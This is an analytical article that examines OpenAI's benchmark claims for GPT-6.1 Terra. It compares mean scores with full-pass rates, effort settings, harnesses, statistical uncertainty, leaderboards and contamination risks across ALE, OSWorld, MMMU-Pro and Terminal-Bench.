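OpenAI's scores are mean scores, which include partial credit. The ALE results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for that model, show this when set beside the archived version 1 ranking from Snorkel AI:

| Model | OpenAI's figure | Mean score in the ranking | Full-pass rate in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.3% | 59.3% | 34.2% |
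| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 55.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.6% | 53.6% | 30.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 48.7% | 48.7% | 25.7% |

Three of the four figures match the mean scores exactly, and none is close to a full-pass rate. Terra's scores must be mean scores too, because the best full-pass rate in that ranking is 38.2%, far below Terra's lowest score.

On a set of 152 tasks, a 15-point gain equals the credit for about 23 complete tasks. Terra could have gained that by fully solving 23 tasks on which its predecessor scored zero, or by earning half a task's more credit on each of 46 tasks, so the gain doesn't necessarily mean that Terra finishes 15% more of the tasks.

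Terra's mean score doesn't show its full-pass rate on version 1 either. In Snorkel AI's ranking, GPT-6 Luna has a higher mean score than GPT-5.6 Luna (50.9% against 49.4%) but a lower full-pass rate (25.0% against 30.3%).

### Where the 15 points come from

OpenAI states the gain as a difference, so the older model's score has to be worked out:

57.6 − 15 = 42.6

Allowing for rounding in the "15", GPT-5.6 Terra scored between about 42 and 43. But OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July launch post for that model family, gives it 50.4%, and Snorkel AI's ranking gives it 50.7%. OpenAI can't have measured the 15 points from either figure, because GPT-6.1 Terra would need a score above 65, and it reaches only 60.0 at max effort.

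The most likely explanation is that OpenAI compared both models at medium effort, while the July table gives GPT-5.6 Terra's best result. In the September post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI notes that its scores "are the maximum at any effort". The July table has no such note, but the same practice there would explain the gap. GPT-5.6 Terra would then have scored nearly 8 points lower at medium effort than at its best setting.

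OpenAI's other launch results make this plausible. 智东西's *OpenAI发GPT-6.1新模型！用十分之一价格，干翻GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch charts, says that the new Terra beats the old one at every effort setting on a visual reasoning test, so OpenAI had run the old model at several settings. The report also says that GPT-5.6 Terra made errors in 53.6% of cases at low effort and about 22% at max on OpenAI's internal test of factual errors. That is a different kind of test, but the old model's results on it depended heavily on effort.

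GPT-5.6 Sol's scores are evidence against effort level as the explanation. By OpenAI's July figures, Sol scored 51.9 on ALE at medium effort and 53.6 at its best, a difference of only 1.7 points. GPT-5.6 Terra would have to be far more sensitive to the effort setting than Sol, the larger model. It may well have been, since a weaker model has more mistakes to catch by thinking longer, but OpenAI's published numbers aren't enough to tell.

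The alternative is that OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Terra again in October and got a lower score. Chance alone is unlikely to produce such a large drop. Most of the figures in OpenAI's July table are within a point of those in Snorkel AI's ranking:

| Model | OpenAI, July | Snorkel AI, version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.7% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50.4% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.3% | 49.4% |
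| GPT-5.5 | 46.9% | 47.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.2% | 45.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 40.5% | 48.7% |

(OpenAI gave two figures for Sol in the same post, 52.7 in the table and 53.6 in the text. LLM Reference lists the lower one as a "standard mode" result, so the higher one may come from a different way of running the model.)

A new harness could change a score by that much, though. In Snorkel AI's ranking, Claude Opus 4.7 at high effort scores 42.5% in Cursor's harness and 31.7% in the Droid harness, a difference of 10.8 points. Newer models seem less sensitive, with Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3.1 Flash each varying by about 1 to 2 points between two harnesses. According to LLM Reference, OpenAI doesn't name the harness behind Terra's scores. OpenAI updated its Codex harness in September to make computer use faster, so the July and October results may not come from the same setup.

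The size of the improvement depends on which setting a customer used before:

| New model | Old model | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra at medium, 57.6% | GPT-5.6 Terra at medium, about 42.6% (calculated) | 15 points |
| GPT-6.1 Terra at max, 60.0% | GPT-5.6 Terra's published score, 50.4% | 9.6 points |
| GPT-6.1 Terra at medium, 57.6% | GPT-5.6 Terra's published score, 50.4% | 7.2 points |
| GPT-6.1 Terra at low, 55.9% | GPT-5.6 Terra's published score, 50.4% | 5.5 points |

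The 15-point figure is relevant to someone who runs both models at medium effort. If the harnesses were similar, the 9.6-point gap better measures how much the best available Terra result has improved. The last row may matter most to a customer who already ran the old model at its best setting, since the new model appears to do better than that even at low effort.

### Whether Terra matches GPT-6 Astra

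After the 15-point claim, OpenAI says that Terra "even performs on par with GPT-6 Astra". Terra scores 57.6% at medium effort, 1.7 points below Astra's 59.3%, and at max effort it scores 0.7 points above Astra. Astra's figure is its best at any setting, so the medium-effort comparison is demanding for Terra, and "on par" is a reasonable description. 智东西 goes further in its headline, claiming that Terra beats Astra at a tenth of the price. The claim that Terra beats Astra rests at most on the 0.7-point lead, and the article itself only calls their performance comparable.

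An equal average could still hide different strengths. Snorkel AI's ranking gives separate version 1 scores for each of ALE's three tiers, and these show where the previous Terra trailed Astra:

| Tier | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6 Astra | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 73.9% | 82.3% | 8.4 points |
| Full-Spectrum | 46.2% | 51.8% | 5.6 points |
| Last-Exam | 14.9% | 27.4% | 12.5 points |

The old model was furthest behind Astra on the hardest tasks. Terra may have caught up everywhere, or it may have passed Astra on easier tasks while remaining behind on the hardest. Its five overall scores are consistent with both possibilities, and the difference matters to customers with unusually difficult work. The version 1.1 results in Snorkel AI's newer ranking suggest that the two models finish about as many tasks, with 51 full passes for Terra and 52 for Astra out of 122, though Astra's mean score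 is 3.3 points higher.

### Why Claude Fable 5's score changed

A model's reported gain or lead can depend heavily on the score given to the older or rival model, as OpenAI's figures for Claude Fable 5 show. OpenAI put Fable 5 at 40.5% in July and 48.7% in September. With the later figure, GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Fable 5 falls from 13.1 points to 4.9, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 9.9 to 1.7, although neither OpenAI model changed.

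Fable 5's safeguards, which send some requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, have far too small an effect to explain a change of 8.2 points in the mean score. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 fully passed 22.8% of the ALE tasks it handled itself. The rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards switched models, and 22.0% overall. These rates imply that the safeguards affected about 15% of the tasks and lowered Fable 5's full-pass rate by less than one point.

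The effect would be much larger if a tester gave those tasks no credit at all. If Fable 5 normally averages 48.7% but scores zero on 15% of the tasks, its average drops to about 41%:

48.7 × 0.85 ≈ 41.4

That is close to OpenAI's July figure. It could be a coincidence, and there is no direct evidence that OpenAI scored the tasks this way, but other testers did have to make this choice. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, another version of the same article, reports that the testing firm Vals AI published two sets of results, one that included Opus 4.8's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% by the first method and 56% by the second.

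Anthropic also changed Fable 5, re-releasing it with additional safeguards. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back heres what changed* reports that the model's score on one part of a software engineering test then fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. Added safeguards would be more likely to lower an ALE score than raise it, so the re-release alone doesn't explain the increase. Snorkel AI warns that Anthropic may have served a weaker variant during the ALE tests, and that rerunning them wouldn't guarantee getting the stronger one.

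The ranking's scores also changed over the summer. DeepLearning.AI reports a full-pass rate of 15.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, while the archived ranking lists 27%. Fable 5's rate rose from 22.0% to 25.7%. OpenAI's September figure for Fable 5 is identical to the ranking's, so OpenAI probably took it from there. It therefore seems most likely that at least part of the change came from the organisers running the models again, perhaps with different settings, or correcting some graders. The treatment of refused tasks is a plausible reason for the rest.

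### How much could be chance

A model's ALE score depends partly on which tasks the organisers happened to choose. With another 150 tasks of the same kind, the model would get a somewhat different score. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error:

standard error = spread of the task scores ÷ √(number of tasks)

The spread is the standard deviation, roughly how far a typical task's score is from the average. As an illustration, suppose it is 0.4 on ALE's scale from 0 to 1. This is a reasonable value for a test where many tasks score near zero and many earn full credit. The largest possible spread for a model that averages 57.6% is 0.49, which would require every task to score either 0 or 1. With 150 tasks:

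0.4 ÷ √150 ≈ 0.033, or 3.3 points

A comparison of two models has uncertainty from both scores. If the models had taken separate sets of 150 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be:

√(3.3² + 3.3²) ≈ 4.6 points

By the usual statistical standard, a gap must be about twice its standard error before chance is an unlikely explanation. Here that means a gap of about 9 points, which would make most comparisons between leading models useless.

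But the models take the same tasks, so comparing their scores task by task removes the uncertainty that comes from a test being generally easy or hard. Suppose an old model scores 0.9 on an easy task, 0.5 on a medium one and 0.1 on a hard one, while a new model scores 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2. Replacing the easy task with another hard one would lower both averages a lot, but the difference between them would still be 0.1, because the new model is better by that amount on every task.

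How much it helps depends on the correlation between the two models' task scores, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. For two models with the same spread:

standard error of the difference = spread × √(2 × (1 − correlation)) ÷ √(number of tasks)

| Correlation | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed to stand out from chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 points | 9.1 points |
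| 0.5 | 3.3 points | 6.4 points |
| 0.8 | 2.1 points | 4.0 points |

The correlation between leading models' scores on ALE tasks is certainly above zero. GPT-5.6 Terra and Astra both do well on the Near-Term tier and badly on the Last-Exam tier, and that gap between tiers alone would produce a correlation of about 0.3. The models probably also tend to find the same tasks hard within each tier, so the true correlation is likely between 0.5 and 0.8. It can't be perfect, because the same agent can score differently when it repeats a task.

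With these assumptions, the main gaps look like this:

| Comparison | Gap | Does it stand out from chance? |
|---|---|---|
| New and old Terra, both at medium | 15 points | Yes, even with no correlation |
| New Terra at max and old Terra's published score | 9.6 points | Yes, though only just with no correlation |
| New Terra at medium and old Terra's published score | 7.2 points | Yes, if the correlation is above about 0.4 |
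| New Terra at low and old Terra's published score | 5.5 points | Only if the correlation is above about 0.6 |
| New Terra at max and at low | 4.1 points | Barely, even at a correlation of 0.8 |
| New Terra at medium and GPT-6 Astra | 1.7 points | No |
| New Terra at max and GPT-6 Astra | 0.7 points | No |

The improvement over GPT-5.6 Terra is therefore very unlikely to be luck, although its size remains uncertain. These calculations account only for chance, not for a different harness, a change in the graders, or any practice OpenAI's models had on the tasks. Picking each model's best score from several effort settings also slightly favours lucky runs.

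The comparison with Astra is much less certain. Even at a correlation of 0.8, Terra at medium effort could be anywhere from about 6 points worse to 2 points better on tasks like these. Under the same assumptions, it would take about 850 tasks to distinguish a 1.7-point gap from chance. The organisers had 1,167 finished task instances in June, most of them private, so they could run a test of that size. They would need somewhat more than 850, because instances that share a workflow tend to succeed or fail together.

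## The public leaderboard: Terra beside other companies' models

The scores behind the 15-point claim come from OpenAI and cover only its own models. The version 1.1 leaderboard, which Snorkel AI publishes, compares Terra with other companies' models on the same 122 tasks. Terra was not listed on launch day, according to LLM Reference, but later ranked fifth by full-pass rate.

| Model | Company | Harness | Effort | Full passes | Full-pass rate | Mean score |
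|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | ALE-Claw | High | 56 | 45.9% | 77.4% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Kimi Code | Max | 53 | 43.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Claude Code | Max | 53 | 43.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Codex | Not stated | 52 | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| **GPT-6.1 Terra** | OpenAI | Codex | Not stated | 51 | 41.8% | 69.8% |
| Hunyuan Hy4 | Tencent | Claude Code | High | 50 | 41.0% | 70.3% |
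| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | ALE-Claw | High | 49 | 40.2% | 69.0% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | Meta | Muse Code | High | 47 | 38.5% | 68.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | OpenClaw | Not stated | 44 | 36.1% | 65.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Kimi Code | Max | 43 | 35.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Codex | Max | 37 | 30.3% | 48.4% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | MiniMax | Codex | Max | 36 | 29.5% | 58.9% |
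| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | MiniMax | Claude Code | Max | 36 | 29.5% | 57.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | ZCode | Max | 32 | 26.2% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | Codex | Off | 7 | 5.7% | 26.5% |

Snorkel AI gives only the percentages. The counts come from multiplying them by 122.

Terra performed strongly for a mid-priced model, fully passing one task fewer than Astra and five fewer than Gemini 4 Carbon. Each task counts for about 0.8 of a percentage point, and one different result could have put Terra level with Astra.

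The gaps in mean score are wider. Terra is 3.3 points behind Astra and 7.6 behind Carbon, which equals the credit for about four and nine complete tasks. By this measure Hunyuan Hy4 also overtakes Terra, which drops to sixth. The average credit that a model earns on the tasks it doesn't fully pass helps explain the difference:

average partial credit = (mean score − full-pass rate) ÷ (100% − full-pass rate)

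For Terra, this is 28.0 ÷ 58.2, or 48%. The figure is 53% for Astra and 58% for Carbon. Carbon has fewer unfinished tasks than Terra (66 versus 71), but its total credit from them is higher.

Terra might fail more gates (failing one reduces a task's score to zero), or it might submit less complete work. A business that uses only finished work would see little difference between Terra and Astra. One that pays people to complete what the agent started might notice Terra's weaker attempts, although the gap to Astra is small enough to be chance. Carbon's lead in mean score is more likely to be real, because under the previous section's assumptions, a gap on 122 tasks has to reach roughly 5 to 7 points to be distinguishable from chance.

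### Newer models at the top

Snorkel AI has since added stronger models. A later summary of the version 1.1 results, on Snorkel AI's page for version 1, has a new top three:

| Model | Company | Full-pass rate | Full passes out of 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 47.5% | 58 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 46.9% | Not a whole number |
| Qwen 4 | Alibaba | 46.7% | 57 |

If the older results still stand, Terra is now eighth at best, seven full passes behind the leader.

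Fable 5.2's 46.9% doesn't match a whole number of passes on 122 tasks, since 57 passes would give 46.7% and 58 would give 47.5%. The figure could be an average of several runs, or it could leave out some tasks, since 53 passes out of 113 gives 46.9%. Snorkel AI marks the Fable and Qwen results with symbols that have no explanation in the summary, so the order of second and third place is uncertain.

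### Who runs the tests, and how often

Snorkel AI doesn't say who ran Terra. It calls the entries "submissions", which suggests that companies can send in their own results. The version 1 ranking seems to include one such result, for a beta model called Agnes that ran in its maker's own harness, with its effort setting "not reported" and no cost estimate. But the organisers must have run at least some of the tests themselves, because their warning about Claude Fable 5 concerns which variant Anthropic served them during the evaluation.

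The leaderboard doesn't simply repeat Moonshot's own result for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot reported a full-pass rate of 43.2% on the 122 tasks, while the leaderboard lists 43.4%. Moonshot's figure doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks, so it is probably an average of several runs. Terra's row can't be a copy of OpenAI's launch chart either, because that chart covers version 1.

The leaderboard results seem to come from single runs, because all 15 pass rates in the main table correspond to whole numbers of passes. If they were averages of two runs, about half would correspond to a whole number plus a half. Some version 1 results were averages. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra's 28.0% corresponds to 42.5 passes out of 152.

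Single runs make close rankings less reliable. Sun and colleagues repeated only some of their June tests because of the cost. If the tiers vary independently, the variation they found for Codex with GPT-5.5 comes to about 1.4 points for the whole test, or 2 points for the difference between two agents. So Terra's 3.3-point deficit to Astra is not much larger than the variation between runs, even before accounting for the organisers' choice of tasks.

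Terra's effort setting is missing too. A blank doesn't mean a low or default setting, because the version 1 ranking leaves the field blank for GPT-5.6 Sol, which Berkeley RDI says ran at xhigh. In OpenAI's own chart, effort changes Terra's score by about 4 points, which is more than the gap between Terra and Astra on this leaderboard.

The effort setting can affect scores far more when a tester turns reasoning off. GPT-5.6 Luna fully passed 30.3% of the tasks in version 1, with no effort setting stated, but only 5.7% in version 1.1, with reasoning off. The change of tasks may explain some of the drop, but Luna's last place is little evidence of how well it performs when it can reason.

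### How much the harness matters

The leaderboard ranks each combination of model and harness. Terra ran in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, while Carbon ran in ALE-Claw, a simple harness from the benchmark group. The leaderboard has no other Terra result that shows how much Codex contributed.

A harness affects the result partly through which earlier information it keeps available to the model. A long task produces more text and images than a model can process at once. The harnesses that Sun and colleagues describe first clear old tool results, then have a model summarise earlier steps, and finally cut whatever still doesn't fit. An agent building a 3D model may then have to find a window's height again, or guess it, if the summary left it out.

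The instructions and tools differ as well. To make ALE-Claw, the group took OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and removed parts that a single test doesn't need, such as scheduled jobs and messaging channels. This shortened the model's standing instructions by about 65%. The group also added a tool for handing desktop work to a separate agent that works from screenshots.

Sun and colleagues measured the effect of the model and the harness on the full-pass rate by changing one at a time:

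| What changed | What stayed the same | Range of full-pass rates | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 models | OpenClaw | 4.3% to 21.1% | 16.8 points |
| 5 harnesses | GPT-5.5 | 19.1% to 24.0% | 4.9 points |
| 3 harnesses | Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.2% to 20.4% | 7.2 points |

They conclude that the choice of model matters about three times as much as the choice of harness. This probably overstates the difference, because they compared 12 models but only three or five harnesses, and a range tends to widen as more things are compared. If the results followed a bell curve, correcting for these unequal numbers would reduce the ratio to between 1.2 and 2.5.

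The 12 models also ranged from very weak to very strong. In the main version 1.1 table, first place leads seventh by only 5.7 points, about as much as changing the harness shifted scores in June. A different harness could therefore reorder the top of the ranking, even if the model matters more across the whole field.

The group's results for two generations of OpenAI models show an even larger effect:

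| Harness | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 20.5% | 21.1% | 0.6 points |
| ALE-Claw | 11.8% | 23.0% | 11.2 points |
| Codex | 7.2% | 24.0% | 16.8 points |

The same upgrade barely raised the full-pass rate in OpenClaw but more than tripled it in Codex. The GPT-5.4 result in Codex may be faulty, since Snorkel AI's version 1 ranking leaves it out. Even without that result, the gain ranges from 0.6 to 11.2 points across harnesses. A customer who runs Terra in another company's harness therefore can't assume that it will beat GPT-5.6 Terra by 15 points.

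There is some evidence that newer models depend less on the harness. MiniMax M3.1 Flash fully passed 36 tasks in Codex and 36 in Claude Code, though not necessarily the same ones. Its mean score was 1.0 point higher in Codex on version 1.1 and 2.1 points higher in Claude Code on version 1, where it ran at lower effort. Differences that small and inconsistent could easily be chance. But this evidence comes from one model, and neither harness was built by that model's maker.

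### Google's own 75.8%

In November, Google reported a mean score of 75.8% on version 1.1 for a Gemini model. According to LLM Reference's record, Google ran all 122 tasks in its own harness, Antigravity-CLI, with the usual five-hour limit and its safety filters on. The record doesn't name the model, so comparing this result with Carbon's 77.4% in ALE-Claw can't show which harness is better.

Google had previously reported full-pass rates on ALE, with 26.3% in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* and 39.5% for Gemini 4 Argon in October. Most of the difference between October's 39.5% and November's 75.8% comes from counting partial credit, so the two figures do not show that Google's performance nearly doubled.

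LLM Reference makes a similar mistake in its trend line, which shows the best ALE score rising by 32.6 points between 23 October and 18 November. It gets that rise by subtracting Moonshot's full-pass rate of 43.2% from Google's mean score of 75.8%. On the version 1.1 leaderboard, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has a mean score of 74.4%, only 1.4 points below Google's.

### Why OpenAI's version 1 scores don't fit here

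Terra scores 69.8% on this leaderboard, compared with a best score of 60.0% in OpenAI's launch chart. The model itself didn't improve between the two results, but most models score higher on version 1.1, and OpenAI may have used a different harness.

GPT-5.6 Terra has no result in the version 1.1 table, so readers can't use the leaderboard to check the 15-point gain. The new model's 69.8% is 19.1 points above the old model's version 1 score of 50.7%, but part of that difference comes from the change of tasks.

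Comparing Terra with GPT-5.6 Sol is risky even within version 1.1. Terra leads Sol by 21.4 points in that version, but OpenAI's best version 1 scores for the two models differ by only 6.4 points. Sol's score fell between the versions, although its effort setting went up from xhigh to max and most other models' scores rose. Unless Terra is much better suited to the tasks that remain in version 1.1, something about Sol's newer run probably lowered its score.

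A rough conversion does allow one check on OpenAI's figures. As an earlier section suggested, the organisers may have removed about 30 tasks on which leading models earned almost nothing. If Terra would have earned nothing on them either, its version 1.1 score converts to:

69.8% × 122 ÷ 152 ≈ 56.0%

OpenAI reported 55.9% to 60.0%, depending on effort, so the two sources roughly agree. The same conversion comes within about a point of the version 1 scores for Astra and Kimi K3, but it puts Claude Opus 5.5 at 57.5% instead of 63.2%. An error that large for Terra would exceed the range of scores in OpenAI's chart. The leaderboard therefore supports the approximate level of OpenAI's scores for Terra, but not any particular score.

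### Could models have trained on the tasks?

Companies may have trained some models on the public tasks, which researchers call contamination. The tasks came out in June, more than four months before Terra. A company could include task descriptions and input files by accident when it collects training text from the web, or it could train on the tasks deliberately.

Sun and colleagues call contamination a central threat to any public test. Their main defenses are to keep some tasks private and to plan to replace the public ones. Agents' Last Exam also records who downloads the reference answers, and anyone who misuses them can be excluded from the leaderboard.

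These measures make it harder to memorise the answers, but a company could still train a model on the tasks without them, because the task descriptions, input files and much of the grading code are public. For the machining task, a company could read the scoring formula, pay a machinist to produce a correct part and have a model attempt the task repeatedly. The skills the model learned might carry over to similar parts, but its score would still overstate how well it handles unfamiliar work.

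Private tasks protect better against contamination only if the organisers use them for the ranking. Snorkel AI says they do, but the pass counts suggest that the ranking uses the 122 public tasks, as an earlier section explained. Contamination could therefore affect the current order. If it had raised every company's scores equally, the scores would be too high but the ranking could still be right. Terra's place would be misleading if OpenAI's models had more or less exposure to the tasks in training than the others.

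A private-task score for Terra would help settle this, but the leaderboard doesn't have one. Claude Opus 4.7 did better on the full collection, which has a smaller share of very hard tasks. If Terra did worse there, that would be a warning sign but not proof, since Terra may have different strengths.

Berkeley RDI plans to expand the collection from about 1,500 tasks to 5,000 by the end of 2026, which would give the organisers many more unseen tasks. To measure the effect of practice, they would need to run the same version of Terra, with the same harness and effort setting, on old and new tasks of similar difficulty.

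## Other tests, and the comparison with GPT-6.1 Sol

OpenAI's launch post gives Terra's results on four other tests: OSWorld 2.1, MMMU-Pro, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1. These results help to check whether Terra's ALE scores reflect its general ability. Each test concentrates on abilities that ALE mixes together, such as operating desktop programs, understanding images or writing commands. The results also provide much of the evidence for comparing Terra with GPT-6.1 Sol, which costs twice as much per token.

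### OSWorld: long jobs in desktop programs

In OSWorld, an agent works on a virtual machine with ordinary software, such as a web browser, a spreadsheet program and an email client. As in ALE, each task starts from a prepared state and a script checks the result, which in OSWorld is the final state of the machine. If an agent had to copy the totals from three emailed invoices into a spreadsheet and export it as a PDF, the script would compare the three cells with the correct amounts and check that the PDF exists.

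Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* reports that version 2.0 has 108 long workflows, and ranks agents on runs of up to 500 steps. As with ALE's two figures, testers can give partial credit or count only full passes. An agent that enters the three totals correctly but omits the PDF would score zero if only full passes count, and perhaps 0.75 with partial credit.

Claude Opus 5 completes 44.3% of the workflows in Snorkel AI's all-or-nothing ranking, but OpenAI reports a score of 70.2% for it in the launch post for GPT-6 Astra. The OpenAI figure includes partial credit and covers only tasks that work without internet access, so partial credit may not explain the whole 26-point difference. An offline set is easier to reuse because live websites change, but it leaves out work on those websites, where people fill in many of their forms.

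OpenAI says GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort beats GPT-5.6 Terra's best result on OSWorld 2.1. This is a stricter comparison than the 15-point claim for ALE, which probably compares both models at medium effort. Even customers who already ran the old model at its best setting should therefore see some improvement on this kind of work.

The older model's score on version 2.0 gives a rough idea of what Terra had to beat. The website Tabbit reproduces OpenAI's July figures, which put GPT-5.6 Terra at 50.2%:

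| Model | OSWorld 2.0 score | Published | Tasks and scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47.5% | July | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50.2% | July | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.6% | July | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | September | Offline set, partial credit |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | September | Offline set, partial credit |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | September | Offline set, partial credit |

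The July figures almost certainly include partial credit too, because GPT-5.6 Sol's 62.6% is far above the best all-or-nothing result. That result belongs to Opus 5, which beats Sol in the September comparison. GPT-5.6 Terra therefore probably finished well under half of the workflows, and an agent can beat its score without finishing most of them.

Version 2.1 revises the same test, and even a small revision can change scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose by 3.1 points between July and September, although the model was the same. Anthropic has also used its own modified tasks and grading for OSWorld 2.0. OpenAI says the Claude scores it listed do not rely on those modifications.

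Effort can matter a great deal on this test. In Snorkel AI's ranking, Opus 5 completes 33.0% of the workflows at medium effort, 36.9% at high, 33.3% at xhigh and 44.3% at max. The ranking seems to leave out some workflows, perhaps ones that didn't run properly, because the listed 44.33% matches 43 passes out of 97 but no whole number of passes out of the full 108. If the 11 missing workflows counted as failures, the max-effort score would be 39.8%.

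Even on OSWorld, a model can score higher without clicking more accurately. ScreenSpot-Pro measures clicking more directly, by having a model locate a given button or icon in a screenshot of professional software. GPT-6 Astra gets 92.7% right, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the error rate fell by about two-thirds. On OSWorld, the share of credit missed fell by only a fifth, from 34.3% to 27.4%. Most of the remaining failures probably have other causes, such as misunderstanding the instructions or losing track of a long task. These problems may also limit Terra's score, however precisely it clicks.

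### MMMU-Pro: questions about images

MMMU-Pro tests image understanding without any clicking. It is a harder version of MMMU, a collection of university-level questions about pictures such as charts, circuit diagrams, medical scans and sheet music. Its creators made three changes in 2024:

1. They removed questions that language models could answer without the picture.
2. They raised the number of answer options from four to as many as ten, which cuts the success rate of blind guessing from 25% to about 10%.
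3. They added a second format, in which the question itself is part of a screenshot or photo, so the model has to read it from the image.

The screenshot format is the most similar to computer use, because a program's window also combines text, symbols and layout. But the model only has to choose an answer, not act on it.

OpenAI says GPT-6.1 Terra nearly matches GPT-6.1 Sol on MMMU-Pro. 智东西 reports that it also beats GPT-5.6 Terra at every effort setting on a visual reasoning test, which is most likely MMMU-Pro.

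MMMU-Pro can detect smaller differences than ALE because it has 1,730 questions in each format. For a model that answers 80% of them correctly, the standard error in one format is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,730) ≈ 0.010, or 1 point

ALE has about 150 tasks, so its standard error is roughly three times as large as MMMU-Pro's. The near tie on MMMU-Pro is therefore fairly good evidence that Terra and Sol understand images about equally well, at least in exam questions. A business that mostly needs a model to read charts, scans or drawings may gain very little by paying more for Sol.

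### Terminal-Bench 4.0: software engineering by command line

Terminal-Bench tests agents on work they can do entirely by typing commands. The agent gets an instruction and a container, a small, isolated computer system. Automatic tests then check the finished result, and the agent earns credit only if the result passes. Version 4.0 consists of software engineering tasks that the organisers keep updating.

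| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70.6% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | OpenAI |
| **GPT-6.1 Terra** | 50.3% | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.5% | OpenAI |

*GPT-6.1 Terra vs Sonnet 5.5 vs Sol* (Aleinikov, 2026) gives the figure for Sonnet 5.5, a Claude model with the same token prices as GPT-6.1 Sol.

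GPT-6.1 Terra scores 28.8 points higher than GPT-5.6 Terra, nearly twice its gain on ALE. It also scores 13 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, the higher-tier model of the summer. Independent results from Snorkel AI make these figures more credible, since they are within about two points of OpenAI's for the four models included in both sets of results.

The jump also fits the earlier suggestion that Terra may have gained points on ALE by writing better scripts. If its whole gain came from the 105 version 1 tasks that agents could attempt from the command line, its average score on them would have to rise by:

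15 × 152 ÷ 105 ≈ 22 points

That is less than its gain on Terminal-Bench, although the two tests have different tasks and scoring.

GPT-6.1 Sol's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 can only be estimated. In Artificial Analysis's own tests, it scored 12 points higher than GPT-6 Sol, the model it replaced. If GPT-6 Sol did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, then GPT-6.1 Sol scores about 49% or more. OpenAI describes GPT-6.1 Sol's coding as close to Astra's, which suggests a score nearer 58%. Terra's 50.3% is near the bottom of that range, so Sol is probably ahead, perhaps by several points. This fits OpenAI's advice to use Sol or Astra for the most complex coding.

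Average scores on this test are also weak evidence of how well a model handles easy jobs. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 87.4% on the older Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to Tabbit's copy of the July figures, but only 21.5% on version 4.0. A company whose coding tasks resemble those in the older test might notice no difference between Terra and Sol.

### Terminal-Bench-Science: research workflows

Terra's clearest win over GPT-6.1 Sol is on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work led by researchers at Stanford University. Scientists contributed its 70 tasks from their own research: 19 in the life sciences, 17 in the physical sciences, 17 in mathematics, nine in engineering and eight in the Earth sciences. An agent might have to calibrate a sensor, reconstruct an image from raw measurements or prove a theorem. Each agent tries every task three times, and automatic tests check the resulting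 analysis, simulation, proof or code.

OpenAI says that Terra at max effort outscores GPT-6.1 Sol on this test and comes within five points of Claude Opus 5.5. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* reports a score of 63.3% for Opus 5.5. If OpenAI used that figure, Terra scores at least 58%. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 8.6%.

| Model | Snorkel AI's ranking | OpenAI's September figures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.1% | 64.6% |
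| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.3% | Not included |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.0% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.4% | 22.4% |

An increase from 8.6% to about 58% would be very large, but part of it may come from how the organisers chose the tasks. They accepted 70 of 920 proposals, and one condition was that the leading models of the time couldn't solve the task easily, so those models were bound to score low. A new model that fails on different tasks will score higher on this set, even if its gain on a random sample of research work would be smaller. The tasks are also public on GitHub, so some may have been in the models' training data.

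The 58% estimate is also uncertain. Claude Fable 5.1's two scores differ by 12.6 points, so the harness, settings or number of attempts can matter a lot. Terra's result could be several points higher or lower if OpenAI measured Opus 5.5 itself or took the score from Anthropic.

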